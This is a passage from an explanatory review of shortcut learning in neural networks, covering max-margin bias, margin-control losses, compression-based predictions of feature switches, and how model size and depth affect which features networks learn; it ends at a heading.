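To look for the same effect in neural networks, researchers built an image dataset in which the shortcut was right half the time, then duplicated the images where it was right until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplication adds no new images, so it leaves the best separating boundary unchanged. Networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the original set, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

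### Shortcuts that more steps do not remove

When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy loss slowly approaches the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the shortest weight vector of all those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut, more training steps bring the network closer to a solution that relies on it.

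Geometric skew leads to this outcome. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the more images a classifier has to separate using the core feature, the larger its weights must be. Separating only the minority therefore takes smaller weights than separating the whole dataset. A classifier can save length by giving the shortcut some weight, which takes care of much of the majority, and using small core weights for the minority. Let R be the length needed for the minority alone divided by the length needed for all the data. For a shortcut input of +1 or −1, and leaving out small correction terms, they prove that

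1 − 2√R ≤ shortcut weight ≤ 1/R − 1

If R is 0.04, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut on a majority example then lowers its margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. The lower bound on the shortcut weight is informative only when R is below 0.25.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that a positive shortcut weight does not always lead to errors, and they give conditions under which it does. Their data have one core input that always equals the label, a shortcut input that is ten times larger and agrees with the label in 90% of examples, and 298 inputs of random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes over the training data, training accuracy was 100% and training loss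 was about one billionth, but test accuracy was below 40%. They also tracked the two groups separately over the first 10,000 passes, during which test accuracy reached about 90% on the majority group but only about 30% on the minority group.

The classifier was using the shortcut for the majority and memorising the noise in the minority. A simplified case shows why this can take smaller weights than using the core input. Suppose 3 of the 1,000 examples are in the minority and there are 300 noise inputs. A weight of 1 on the core input alone gives every example a margin of at least 1. A shortcut weight of 0.2 gives the majority a margin of 2 and the minority a margin of −2. Adding noise weights matched to the three minority examples, with a total length of about 0.3, raises the minority margins by about 3 and typically changes the majority margins by only 0.3. The combined length of the shortcut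 and noise weights is about 0.36, which is less than 1, so the max-margin criterion favours this solution over using the core input alone.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut more weight than the core feature when the shortcut input is large enough, the minority is less than a tenth of the data, and there are enough noise inputs relative to the size of the minority. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. Training for more steps does not help. With enough additional data from the same source, the theorem no longer applies, because the minority grows while the number of noise inputs stays the same.

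### Controlling the margin

Puli and colleagues' remedy is to ask for equal margins instead of large ones. In their linear task, a classifier that has the same positive margin on every training example must ignore both the shortcut and the noise, provided that there are more examples than inputs. The shortcut raises some margins and lowers others, and there is too little noise to even them out. They therefore propose several losses, called margin control, that fall as the margin rises to a chosen level and then increase again. One of them is the spectral decoupling loss:

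loss = ln(1 + e^−margin) + penalty × margin²

With a penalty of 0.1, this is lowest at a margin of about 1.2, for majority and minority examples alike.

Pezeshki and colleagues derived the same loss from gradient starvation, but Puli and colleagues show that a key assumption of that derivation fails in their linear task, even though the loss still works there. Equal margins explain why it works in that task and why the other margin control losses work. The two accounts are compatible in practice, since limiting the margin also keeps the majority's gradients from vanishing.

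In Puli and colleagues' experiments on real data, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut. They chose the training settings for these results by worst-group accuracy on held-out images. When they chose the settings without information about groups, the gains were similar, from 69.1% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 57.5% to 70.3% on CelebA. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

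The size of the benefit depends heavily on how well the ordinary network was tuned. Pezeshki and colleagues had reported a rise in accuracy on CelebA from 40.35% to 83.24%, a large gain mostly because their ordinary network started much lower. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay could shift an ordinary network's accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. Their best ordinary network used a high learning rate and strong weight decay, and its loss was about 0.4 on both the majority and the minority. They interpret this as accidental margin control, in which unstable training keeps the margins from growing.

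## How the amount of training data decides between shortcut and core feature

More training steps did not stop Puli and colleagues' linear classifier from relying on its shortcut, but enough extra data from the same source could have. Marty and colleagues propose a way to calculate how much data is enough. They treat learning as data compression, in which a trained network behaves like the shortest available description of its training labels, and which description is shortest depends on the number of examples.

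### Describing labels in two parts

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same N images, but only the sender has the labels. With two equally common classes, sending the labels directly takes one bit per label. A two-part code may take fewer bits. In this code, the sender first sends a model that predicts the labels from the images, then the extra information the receiver needs to recover the labels from the model's predictions. If the model assigns probability p to the correct label, a good code needs −log₂ p bits for that label, which is the cross-entropy loss in bits.

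Even the best possible predictor may leave some uncertainty about the labels, which adds the same cost whichever model the sender picks. Without that shared cost, the expected length of the message is

total cost = M + c × N

where M is the number of bits needed to describe the model and c is its excess cost, the number of bits per example beyond what the best possible predictor needs. The sender pays M once but pays c for every example. A simple, inaccurate model is therefore cheapest for a small dataset, and a complex, accurate one for a large dataset.

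Two models cost the same when M₁ + c₁N = M₂ + c₂N, so the preference switches at

N = (M₂ − M₁) / (c₁ − c₂)

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works. The third model uses every cue specific to a single data source, such as a particular hospital.

| Model | Model bits | Excess bits per example | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
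| Shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 500,100 |
| Core feature | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 2,500 | 52,000 |
| Every cue | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The shortcut is preferable below about 4,200 training examples (1,900/0.45), the core feature between that size and 360,000 examples (18,000/0.05), and the every-cue model above that.

Such a range does not always exist. If the core feature took 19,000 bits to encode instead of 2,000, the preferred model would change directly from the shortcut to the every-cue model at 39,800 examples, and no amount of data from this source would favour the core feature.

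The agreement rate A affects when the switch happens by changing how many extra bits per example the shortcut needs to encode the labels. If the core feature always gives the right label, that number is −A log₂ A − (1 − A) log₂(1 − A), which is 0.29 bits at an agreement rate of 95% and 0.08 bits at 99%. With a gap of 1,900 model bits, the switch to a core feature that needs no extra bits would happen after about 6,600 examples at 95% agreement and 23,500 at 99%. At 100%, the shortcut needs no extra bits either, so the switch never happens.

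The formula also gives a rough threshold for Waterbirds. Over the 4,795 images, a predictor that uses only the background needs about 1,370 more bits to encode the labels than a perfect one. By this account, a network should learn to recognise birds only if doing so adds fewer than 1,370 bits to the model's description. Memorising the 240 exceptions would not save bits, because specifying which images they are also takes about 1,370. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of extra model bits needed, since a pretrained network already contains part of the description. That may be why Sagawa and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50 learned as much about birds as it did.

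### Why more data can bring back unreliable features

In the invented example, the core feature eventually stops being the best choice because other cues could save a further 0.05 bits per example. Over 360,000 examples, that adds up to 18,000 bits, enough to offset the extra bits needed to describe a much more complicated model.

Such a switch could happen in the pneumonia study, since recognising the hospital improves the prediction. Marty and colleagues use the term "environment" for a source of data with its own relation between features and labels. Their most accurate model estimates which environment an input came from, then predicts the label from the pattern in that environment. Recognising environments can take many model bits, and with a small dataset the gain in accuracy saves fewer bits than this. A small dataset can therefore keep a network relying on the core feature. With more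 data, the network learns to recognise its training environments, which doesn't help in a new environment and may make its predictions worse.

(In the pneumonia study itself, the hospital was easy to recognise, so there may have been no protective range at all.)

An ordinary held-out test would not reveal this upper limit, because accuracy on new examples from the same environments keeps improving as the network goes past it. If the core feature determines the label perfectly, there is no upper limit, because the other cues add no information.

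All of this applies when the added data comes from the same mixture of environments. Adding new environments can make the shortcut less accurate on average, which raises its excess loss, so the network switches to the core feature with less data.

### Estimating the number of model bits

To test the formula, one needs a value for M. Writing out the weights would not do. Marty and colleagues' network has about 853,000 parameters, which take 27 million bits at 32 bits each, whether the network uses a colour or a shape. They instead use prequential coding, a method that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits to Dawid (1984). It works as follows:

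1. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure.
2. The sender encodes the first label using the network's prediction, and the receiver decodes it with the same prediction.
3. Both train their networks on the labels sent so far. Because they follow the same procedure, their networks stay identical.
4. They repeat this for each remaining label.

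At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can produce the final network without any further message, so the bits sent must cover both. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels with the final network gives an estimate of the model bits. On a graph of the loss against the number of examples, this estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. For example, suppose each label takes 1 bit for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 900, and 0.1 bits from then on. The estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.4 × 900, or 450 bits.

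By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples, rather than if it needs few linear pieces or parameters. To isolate a feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the others so that only that feature predicted the label. Retraining after every label would take too long, so they trained a new network at each of a series of exponentially growing dataset sizes and used it to encode the next block of labels. They also cut the curves short to get simpler, less accurate versions of each model, such as one that recognises only the rough shapes of digits.

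Every bit in the message encodes a label, so it isn't obvious that the subtraction measures the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the excess is, on average, at least the description length of the trained weights, under a code suited to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. The proof needs a condition that fails when a network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that its weights nearly identify the training labels.

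That theorem gives Marty and colleagues only limited support. Networks trained on very small datasets often memorise, so the theorem's condition may fail there. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, while the formula for the switch uses the difference between two models' bits, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues trained 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.92 between the excess and the gap between training and test loss. Their test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so this correlation is evidence about overfitting rather than shortcuts.

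Earlier work also compared features by description length. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), following a method by Lovering and colleagues (2021), reports four tasks for GPT-2 in which the spurious feature took between 0.29 and 3.42 times as many bits as the intended one. This ratio ranks the features by availability. Marty and colleagues also use the number of excess bits per example, which lets them predict a switch at a particular dataset size.

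### The test on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST from EMNIST, a larger collection of 280,000 handwritten digits. The network has to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and each image can carry up to three cues. The digit's shape is the core feature. The second cue is the digit's colour, red or green, and its relation to the label is reversed between two environments. The third is a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels in the last column of the image. Each environment has its own set of watermarks, so a network that memorises them can identify which environment an image comes from.

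In the first set-up, there is no useful watermark and the digit always gives the right label. Three quarters of the images come from one environment, so colour is a shortcut with an agreement rate of 75%. In the second set-up, the environments are equally common, so colour alone is useless. The digit gives the right label only 85% of the time, because the researchers flipped 15% of the labels before assigning the colours. Colour and watermark together always give the right label, but a network has to memorise 100 watermarks to use this combination.

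They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on datasets of different sizes. To measure reliance on a feature, they shuffled it among the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. In the first set-up, networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on the digit when trained on more. In the second, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and networks relied on the watermark at larger ones. Both switches happened around the predicted sizes.

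Marty and colleagues then varied the cues. When colour was less reliable, the network switched to the digit with less training data. When the digit was less reliable, the network switched to the watermark with less data, but when there were more watermark patterns, it needed more data to make that switch. Across all these configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the network switched had a correlation of 0.976. The predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee.

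The researchers estimated model bits from networks that learned one feature in isolation and did not adjust the estimate to match the networks that had to choose between features, which makes the test stricter. However, the test still uses the results of some training runs to predict the results of others. It shows that data requirements measured separately can predict which feature a network learns when features compete, but it does not explain why gradient descent should act like a compressor.

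The candidate models use separate features, so the predicted preference jumps from one to the other. Real networks changed gradually and used both features near the switch. Qiu and colleagues found that a network can also keep its shortcut units long after it has learned the core feature. Natural images contain many overlapping, partly reliable features, and it is unclear how to isolate each one by shuffling. The method also takes a lot of compute because every point on a curve requires training a new network, so the test used small networks and simple images.

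In the second set-up, neither colour nor watermark is correlated with the label on its own, so the network has to find the combination, much as it does in a parity task. The late switch to the watermark may partly reflect how hard that combination is to find, as well as the number of patterns to memorise.

### More examples or more steps

The formula contains the number of examples but not the number of steps. Marty and colleagues trained each network until its loss stopped improving, so that the number of steps would not be the limit. But they stopped a run after three passes without enough improvement, and with batches of 64, three passes over 640 examples take only 30 steps, so some runs on small datasets may have ended on a plateau that more steps would have overcome.

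Waterbirds shows why training data and compute need separate treatment. The formula gives the same answer after one pass over the images as after 300, although Sagawa and colleagues' network did far better on its worst group after 300. The formula can apply only to the network trained for 300 passes. On Colored MNIST, Li and colleagues improved accuracy by using smaller batches, without adding examples. Marty and colleagues could allow for this, because M depends on the whole training procedure and may differ between batch sizes, but they used only one batch size.

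In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem about XOR, the network has plenty of data but too few training steps. Without a shortcut, a network can learn XOR of two inputs among d from about d examples, up to a power of log d. One version of the theorem uses very small starting weights and very large batches, so the network sees many times more examples than that, yet it still follows the shortcut at the end of the run. Larger batches add examples without adding steps, and small starting weights slow the learning of XOR further. An ideal compressor given all those examples could well select XOR over the shortcut.

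An ideal compressor also has unlimited time to search. Naming the four core inputs of a parity task with 50 inputs takes only log₂(230,300), or about 18 bits. A shortcut with an agreement rate of 90% takes an extra 0.47 bits per example, so by the formula the parity should give the shorter total code after about 40 examples, but gradient descent needs far more examples to learn it. Prequential coding largely avoids this error because it uses the learning curve of an actual network, so a feature that takes many examples to find gets a long code.

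In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed compute budget. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but without its secret starting value, no observer with a realistic budget can tell its output from noise. The learnable structure in a dataset therefore depends on the compute available. Their simplest estimate of epiplexity is again the area under the loss curve above its final level. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, which may or may not be useful for a given task under new conditions.

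### The same trade-off in transformers

The closest independent test uses online training, so it cannot separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more steps. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on three tasks, one involving urns of coloured balls. The network is given a sequence of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next. It can estimate the mix of colours from the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn, or it can memorise the training urns, infer which one the balls came from, and use that urn's mix. Memorising is more accurate on the training urns, but it takes a more complex model and fails on new urns.

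With a moderate number of urns, the networks first used the general method and later switched to memorising. This resembles the upper limit in Marty and colleagues' account, where more data favour a complex solution that works only under the training conditions. (The number of distinct training tasks also changes the outcome, which belongs to the study of transformers.) Wurgaft and colleagues predict the switch at

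N = (complexity gap / (γ × loss gap))^(1/(1 − α))

Here α describes how quickly the loss falls with training, and γ is a constant. They measure complexity by compressing the code and data for each method with ordinary file compressors, then raising the result to a power β. When α = 0, β = γ = 1, and both gaps are in bits, the formula is the same as Marty and colleagues'. With α = 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the number of examples instead of doubling it.

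After fitting α, β and γ to some of the runs, they predicted the networks' behaviour closely, including in conditions they had not used for fitting. The predicted preference for memorising correlated with the measured one at 0.98 or more in all three tasks. With three fitted constants, this theory is more flexible than Marty and colleagues', so its good fit is somewhat less surprising. The best value of β was also lower for wider networks, which memorised more readily, so the penalty for complexity depends on the network as well as on the feature.

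The length of a model's description may also depend on the amount of data. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues derive a two-part code in which this length grows in proportion to log N, because a larger dataset justifies specifying the weights more precisely. The extra bits needed to encode the data with a less accurate model still grow in proportion to N and eventually outweigh the longer description, so switches still occur, but at different dataset sizes than with a fixed M. Urdshals and colleagues note that the theory explains such switches for Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings of the weights, but that the evidence for gradient descent is only empirical. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies the same theory to transformers that lose a general solution during training, and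 also notes that nobody has derived the right complexity measure for deep learning in general.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain similar switches without assuming a penalty on complexity. In their small transformer, one part of the network learns to memorise while another learns to generalise, and their relative speeds determine which one prevails. They argue that a limited capacity to memorise is not the cause. Their account is hard to separate from the compression account because prequential coding also measures how fast a network learns. Training on a fixed dataset for different numbers of steps would help to distinguish them, because the amount of data could not explain any change in the solution the network learned.

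## How model size changes what is learned

A small network memorises less readily than a large one, but it may also lack the capacity to learn everything that could be learned from the training data. In that case, it will not learn the missing features even with more data or more training steps.

### A loss that small models cannot reach

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a formula that researchers fit to the loss of language models:

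loss = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that no model can remove. The other symbols are fitted constants. More data shrinks only the last term, so a model with N parameters cannot get below L₀ + a/N^α, although a larger model with enough data can.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much larger the second model must be. Huang and colleagues use exponents of about 0.46 for parameters and 0.51 for data. If the larger model's compute is split between parameters and tokens in the best way, the data term is α/β times the parameter term, so its loss above L₀ is about 1.9 × a/N^α. By this estimate, a model a little over four times larger reaches a loss that the smaller one would not reach with unlimited data. (Huang and colleagues instead compare two exponents, 0.46 with unlimited data and 0.34 with the best use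 of compute. The formula gives both curves the same exponent, but the argument does not need them to differ.)

Researchers fit such formulas to finite training runs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may not hold indefinitely. The formula also describes average loss, so it does not show which part of the data the small model fails to learn.

### Which features a narrow network keeps

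One experiment used linear networks trained on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, each of which depends on its own directions in the input. Each network compresses every input to N numbers, where N is its width, and a separate output layer for each task computes the answer from those numbers. The networks could learn each task individually, so any failure comes from having to learn the mixture.

Each direction is a feature, and its strength is the amount of its task's squared error that it accounts for. They define

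utility = task frequency × feature strength

With the best output layers, the total loss is the sum of the utilities of the features the network leaves out. A network of width N therefore minimizes this loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the examples and has five features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature of strength 1/2.

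| Feature | Utility | Smallest width that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.900 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.225 | 2 |
| Common task, third | 0.100 | 3 |
| Common task, fourth | 0.056 | 4 |
| Rare task | 0.050 | 5 |
| Common task, fifth | 0.036 | 6 |

A network of width four can remove 94% of the total loss without learning anything about the rare task. More training would not change this, because replacing the fourth common feature with the rare one would raise the loss slightly. A network of width five is wide enough to keep the rare feature. Even a network of width three would keep it if the rare task made up 20% of the examples instead of 10%, because the task's utility would then be 0.1.

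The trained networks closely followed this rule. When the tasks also differed in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted which features a network kept, but utility still did. Huang and colleagues trained networks of six widths, from 8 to 256, on fresh examples for 100,000 steps and extended some runs to a million. Tasks that a network had not learned by step 100,000 did not improve in the longer runs, so more steps and data could not make up for a network that was too small. Width here affects which features a network can hold, which is a different benefit from the parallel search that helps with parities.

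### Learning a rare task and forgetting it again

A narrow network does respond to rare examples, but it loses what it learned from them. Huang and colleagues show this with a single hidden unit that has to serve two tasks. Let θ be the angle between the unit's direction and the direction that the common task needs. The rare task needs the direction at right angles to it. With learning rate η, a step on the rare task increases θ by about η sin 2θ, and a step on the common task reduces it by the same amount. If θ is small and G common-task steps follow a rare one, then

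θ after G steps ≈ e^(−2ηG) × θ before them

With a learning rate of 0.01, 67% of the angle remains after 20 common-task steps and 14% after 100, so after 100 steps, learning from the next rare example starts almost from the beginning. With a second hidden unit, each unit can specialise in one task.

In wider networks, the common tasks also stop interfering once the network has learned them well. The size of their combined gradient is at most

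2 × √(highest common utility × common-task loss still unexplained)

As the unexplained loss approaches zero, so does the pressure on the network to overwrite anything else it has learned. Learning a common task well therefore helps the network learn a rare one, since the two tasks have different examples. In gradient starvation, a well-learned shortcut instead slows learning of the core feature, because both features explain the same examples.

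Huang and colleagues tested retention separately from frequency by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then putting all the missed examples into one batch, which kept the overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each such batch and lost it before the next, while wide ones retained enough to build on. Longer gaps harmed learning at every width, but much more in narrow networks.

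### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then inserted invented tasks into the training text of OLMo, a family of language models with public code. They trained five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens, or about 50,000 steps. For each task, they chose 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example has two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is whether the first value is lower than the second. In the addition task, the answer is the token whose value equals the sum, with 100 subtracted if the sum is 100 or more. They trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested on the rest, so a model could not pass by memorising pairs.

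A task appeared as often as about 1,000 times per batch or as rarely as once every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. On the addition task, only larger models that saw many examples learned to answer new pairs.

Larger models use more compute for the same number of steps. But with one comparison example per batch, they also had a lower task loss at equal compute. The smaller models did as well at first, but then their loss levelled off. When the task was ten to a hundred times more common, models of all sizes had about the same task loss whenever their general language loss was the same. In that range, larger models mainly learned faster.

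Huang and colleagues inserted one comparison example in every batch, or 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth, so the total number stayed the same. Longer gaps left the models with a higher loss on the task, as they had in the linear networks.

Huang and colleagues also looked for interference by measuring the cosine similarity between gradients in the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In batches that contained the task, the similarity between the whole batch's gradient and the task's own gradient was 0.08 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 for the 300-million-parameter model. The gradient from ordinary text alone should be unrelated to the task's gradient. Their similarity was close to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model but 0.10, with a spread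 of 0.09, in the 20-million-parameter model. Huang and colleagues interpret this as interference. The result shows that the two kinds of learning overlap in the small model, but it is not direct evidence of forgetting, because a positive similarity means that ordinary text pushed the model towards the task on average. The spacing experiment is stronger evidence of forgetting.

The authors present their account as one of several explanations, along with limits on what a small model can represent and how efficiently it uses data. They did not test larger language models or heavily overtrained ones. Their invented tasks were about as frequent as tasks that OLMo normally learns, so extremely rare tasks may behave differently. They trained only linear networks for a million steps, so a language model's loss curve that is flat at 50,000 steps might still fall later, as the curves for parities do.

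### From rare tasks to shortcuts

Huang and colleagues did not study shortcuts, so applying their rule to shortcuts is an inference. The closest equivalent to a rare task is the minority group, where only the core feature gives the right label. If labels are +1 and −1 and the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, the best prediction from the shortcut alone reduces squared-error loss from 1 to 0.19, and the core feature can remove the rest. If the core feature needs five directions of equal value, each removes about 0.04. A network that also has to learn many other things could easily represent features of other tasks instead of those five directions, while a larger network might have room for them too.

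The same reasoning suggests that making a network larger would not remove the shortcut. Under the utility rule, a wider network keeps everything a narrower one keeps and adds more. So it could learn to recognise the bird and still respond to the background, much as Qiu and colleagues' networks kept their shortcut units.

The theory does not strictly cover this case. It assumes that features of different tasks are independent and that the network is given each example's task. Here, a shortcut and a core feature predict the same label, and the network gets no indication of which images belong to the minority. On a small fixed dataset, a larger network can also use its extra capacity to memorise the minority examples instead of learning the core feature.

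### Larger networks that did worse on minority groups

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) report a result that seems to contradict the benefits of size, which they attribute to memorisation. They trained a ResNet-10 at widths from 1 to 96 on the CelebA hair-colour task, using reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example so that every group counts equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of new images in the worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%, even though their average error was lower.

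The same happened on Waterbirds with a simpler classifier, whose inputs are random combinations of a pretrained network's features. Its worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% with enough combinations to fit all the training images.

These results are for reweighted training. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size, so it had little room to rise in larger networks. Reweighting helped small networks because they could not fit the minority images without using the core feature. A network large enough to fit every image can do so without that feature. In the linear case, long training leads to the same max-margin classifier with or without the weights.

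Sagawa and colleagues propose that large networks tend towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. Suppose there are 3,000 training examples, a shortcut with an agreement rate of 90%, and a core feature that points to the wrong label 16% of the time. Relying on the shortcut would require memorising 300 examples, and relying on the core feature about 480. At an agreement rate of 80%, the shortcut would require memorising 600, so the core feature would require less memorisation. This count simplifies their theorem, which concerns linear classifiers and requires an agreement rate of at least 99.95%. In their simulations, larger models did worse on the minority only when the majority was large and the shortcut was less noisy than the core feature.

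If this explanation is right, discarding majority examples should help large networks, because it leaves fewer examples that the core feature misclassifies. This held on CelebA, where a large network trained on only 3.4% of the training images, with equal numbers from each group, had a worst-group error of 15.1%. On this balanced data, larger networks did better on the worst group as well as on average.

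### Pretraining and class balance

Later work has mostly found that size does not hurt under ordinary training. Pham, Chan and colleagues (*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, 2021) trained image and language models of many widths and depths until they fitted nearly all the training data. Among networks trained from scratch, worst-group error was about the same at every size. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the shortcut. On CelebA, size made little difference even with pretraining. Pretraining a larger network takes more compute, so its advantage may come from better features as well as extra capacity.

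Balancing the classes can change how model size affects worst-group accuracy. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. They balanced the number of waterbirds and landbirds, for example, without using any information about backgrounds. With a suitable balancing method, larger models had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points for models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points for models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models had the same or lower worst-group accuracy. The best method varied between datasets. Discarding examples from the larger class worked well on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where it removed many of the scarce images of landbirds on water.

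Theory offers one reason why ordinary training can leave a shortcut in place however wide the network is. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied very wide networks whose hidden weights are random and stay fixed. They proved that such a network makes the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty on large weights, even if nobody adds a penalty. The penalty encourages reliance on the shortcut because splitting weight between two correlated inputs costs less than putting it all on one. Its strength, when nobody adds one, is

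effective penalty = k × number of inputs / number of examples

where k depends on the activation function and is about 0.1 for tanh. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the effective penalty is 0.04, and the network relies noticeably on the shortcut. Widening the network does not reduce this value, but ten times as many examples would cut it to 0.004. In their experiments, a value of about 0.005 left almost no reliance.

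Other simplified models also show limits to the benefits of size. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) found that linear regression becomes less accurate on the minority group as the model grows, when the signal is strong relative to the noise. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) found that some differences in error between groups remain as models get larger. None of these models learns new features in its hidden layer, so they provide little evidence about how pretrained networks benefit from size.

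### When a stronger shortcut helps a deeper network

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that a higher agreement rate can make a network more likely to learn the core feature. Their small transformers read five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and predict whether the sum is odd or even. The shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. Chou and Hoang trained each network on a fixed set of 16,384 sequences for 15,000 passes and tested it on sequences where the shortcut is always wrong. A run counted as generalising if the network got every test sequence right at any regular check. The table gives the share of 30 runs that generalised. Heads are the parts of a layer that carry out attention.

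| Network | Agreement rate 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At an agreement rate of 50%, the shortcut does not predict the label, yet the largest network never generalised. Chou and Hoang suggest that the network needed the shortcut to become saturated, meaning learned so well that majority examples produce little gradient while minority examples still produce large ones. A two-layer network can respond to those large gradients by learning the sum, whereas a single-layer network keeps relying on the shortcut.

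The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because Chou and Hoang did not test whether intervening on the gradients would change the outcome. At an agreement rate of 90%, both one-layer and two-layer networks learned the shortcut early. In the two-layer, two-head networks that went on to generalise, attention moved away from the largest number, and the majority and minority gradients stopped opposing each other. The gradients remained opposed in those that did not generalise. But at an agreement rate of 50%, the gradients stopped opposing each other in 28 of 30 runs of the same network, and none generalised.

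They also report that, at the end of training, minority gradients were about 17 times as large as majority gradients in the two-layer, two-head networks and about 9 times as large in the one-layer, one-head networks. These figures compare averages over equally large sets of examples. The training data had nine majority examples for every minority one, so at a ratio of 9 the two groups had about equal total influence on training, and at a ratio of 17 the minority had nearly twice as much as the majority. Because the gradients were measured at the end of training, the larger ratio could be a result of learning the sum rather than a cause of it.

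The benefit of depth did not appear in every task. In a version with three classes, where the shortcut is the remainder when the largest number is divided by 3, the one-layer, one-head network generalised in up to 50% of runs, while no two-layer network did so in more than 27%. In an easier version of the original task, with numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head network generalised in all ten runs even at an agreement rate of 50%. Generalisation was often temporary. On the original task, with stronger weight decay and an agreement rate of 90%, the same network generalised in 21 of 30 runs, but 15 of those runs later returned to the shortcut.

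These results need not conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that a stronger shortcut delays learning of the core feature. Saturation increases the minority's share of the gradient, but the total signal for the core feature still falls. The experiments also differed, since Qiu and colleagues timed learning on fresh examples, whereas Chou and Hoang reused a fixed dataset and counted how many runs succeeded. Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks almost never succeeded without a useful shortcut, so there was little successful learning for a shortcut to delay.

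The shortcut may also have helped because the largest number is one of the five that make up the sum, whereas Qiu and colleagues' shortcut used different inputs from the core feature. Learning whether the largest number is odd or even could be a first step towards the full answer, as in a staircase function. This would also fit Chou and Hoang's results with three classes, where the two-layer, two-head network did better when the shortcut agreed with the label either more or less often than chance, since in both cases the number used by the shortcut carries information about the label. Adding a sixth number that serves as the shortcut but does not count towards the sum would help separate this explanation from saturation.

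## Heuristics and general algorithms in transformers

In Chou and Hoang's experiments, the shortcut was to look at the largest number instead of adding all five. Many shortcuts in transformers are similar procedures that give the right answer on typical inputs, while the intended algorithm works on all inputs. Whether a network learns the algorithm depends partly on how much computation it can do on a single input.

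A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its input. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain and where they are. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. The layers run one after another, and the number of layers, called the depth, is the same for every input. A six-layer network therefore performs six rounds of computation whether the input has 10 tokens or 1,000, and training it for longer doesn't change that.

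### Automata in a few layers

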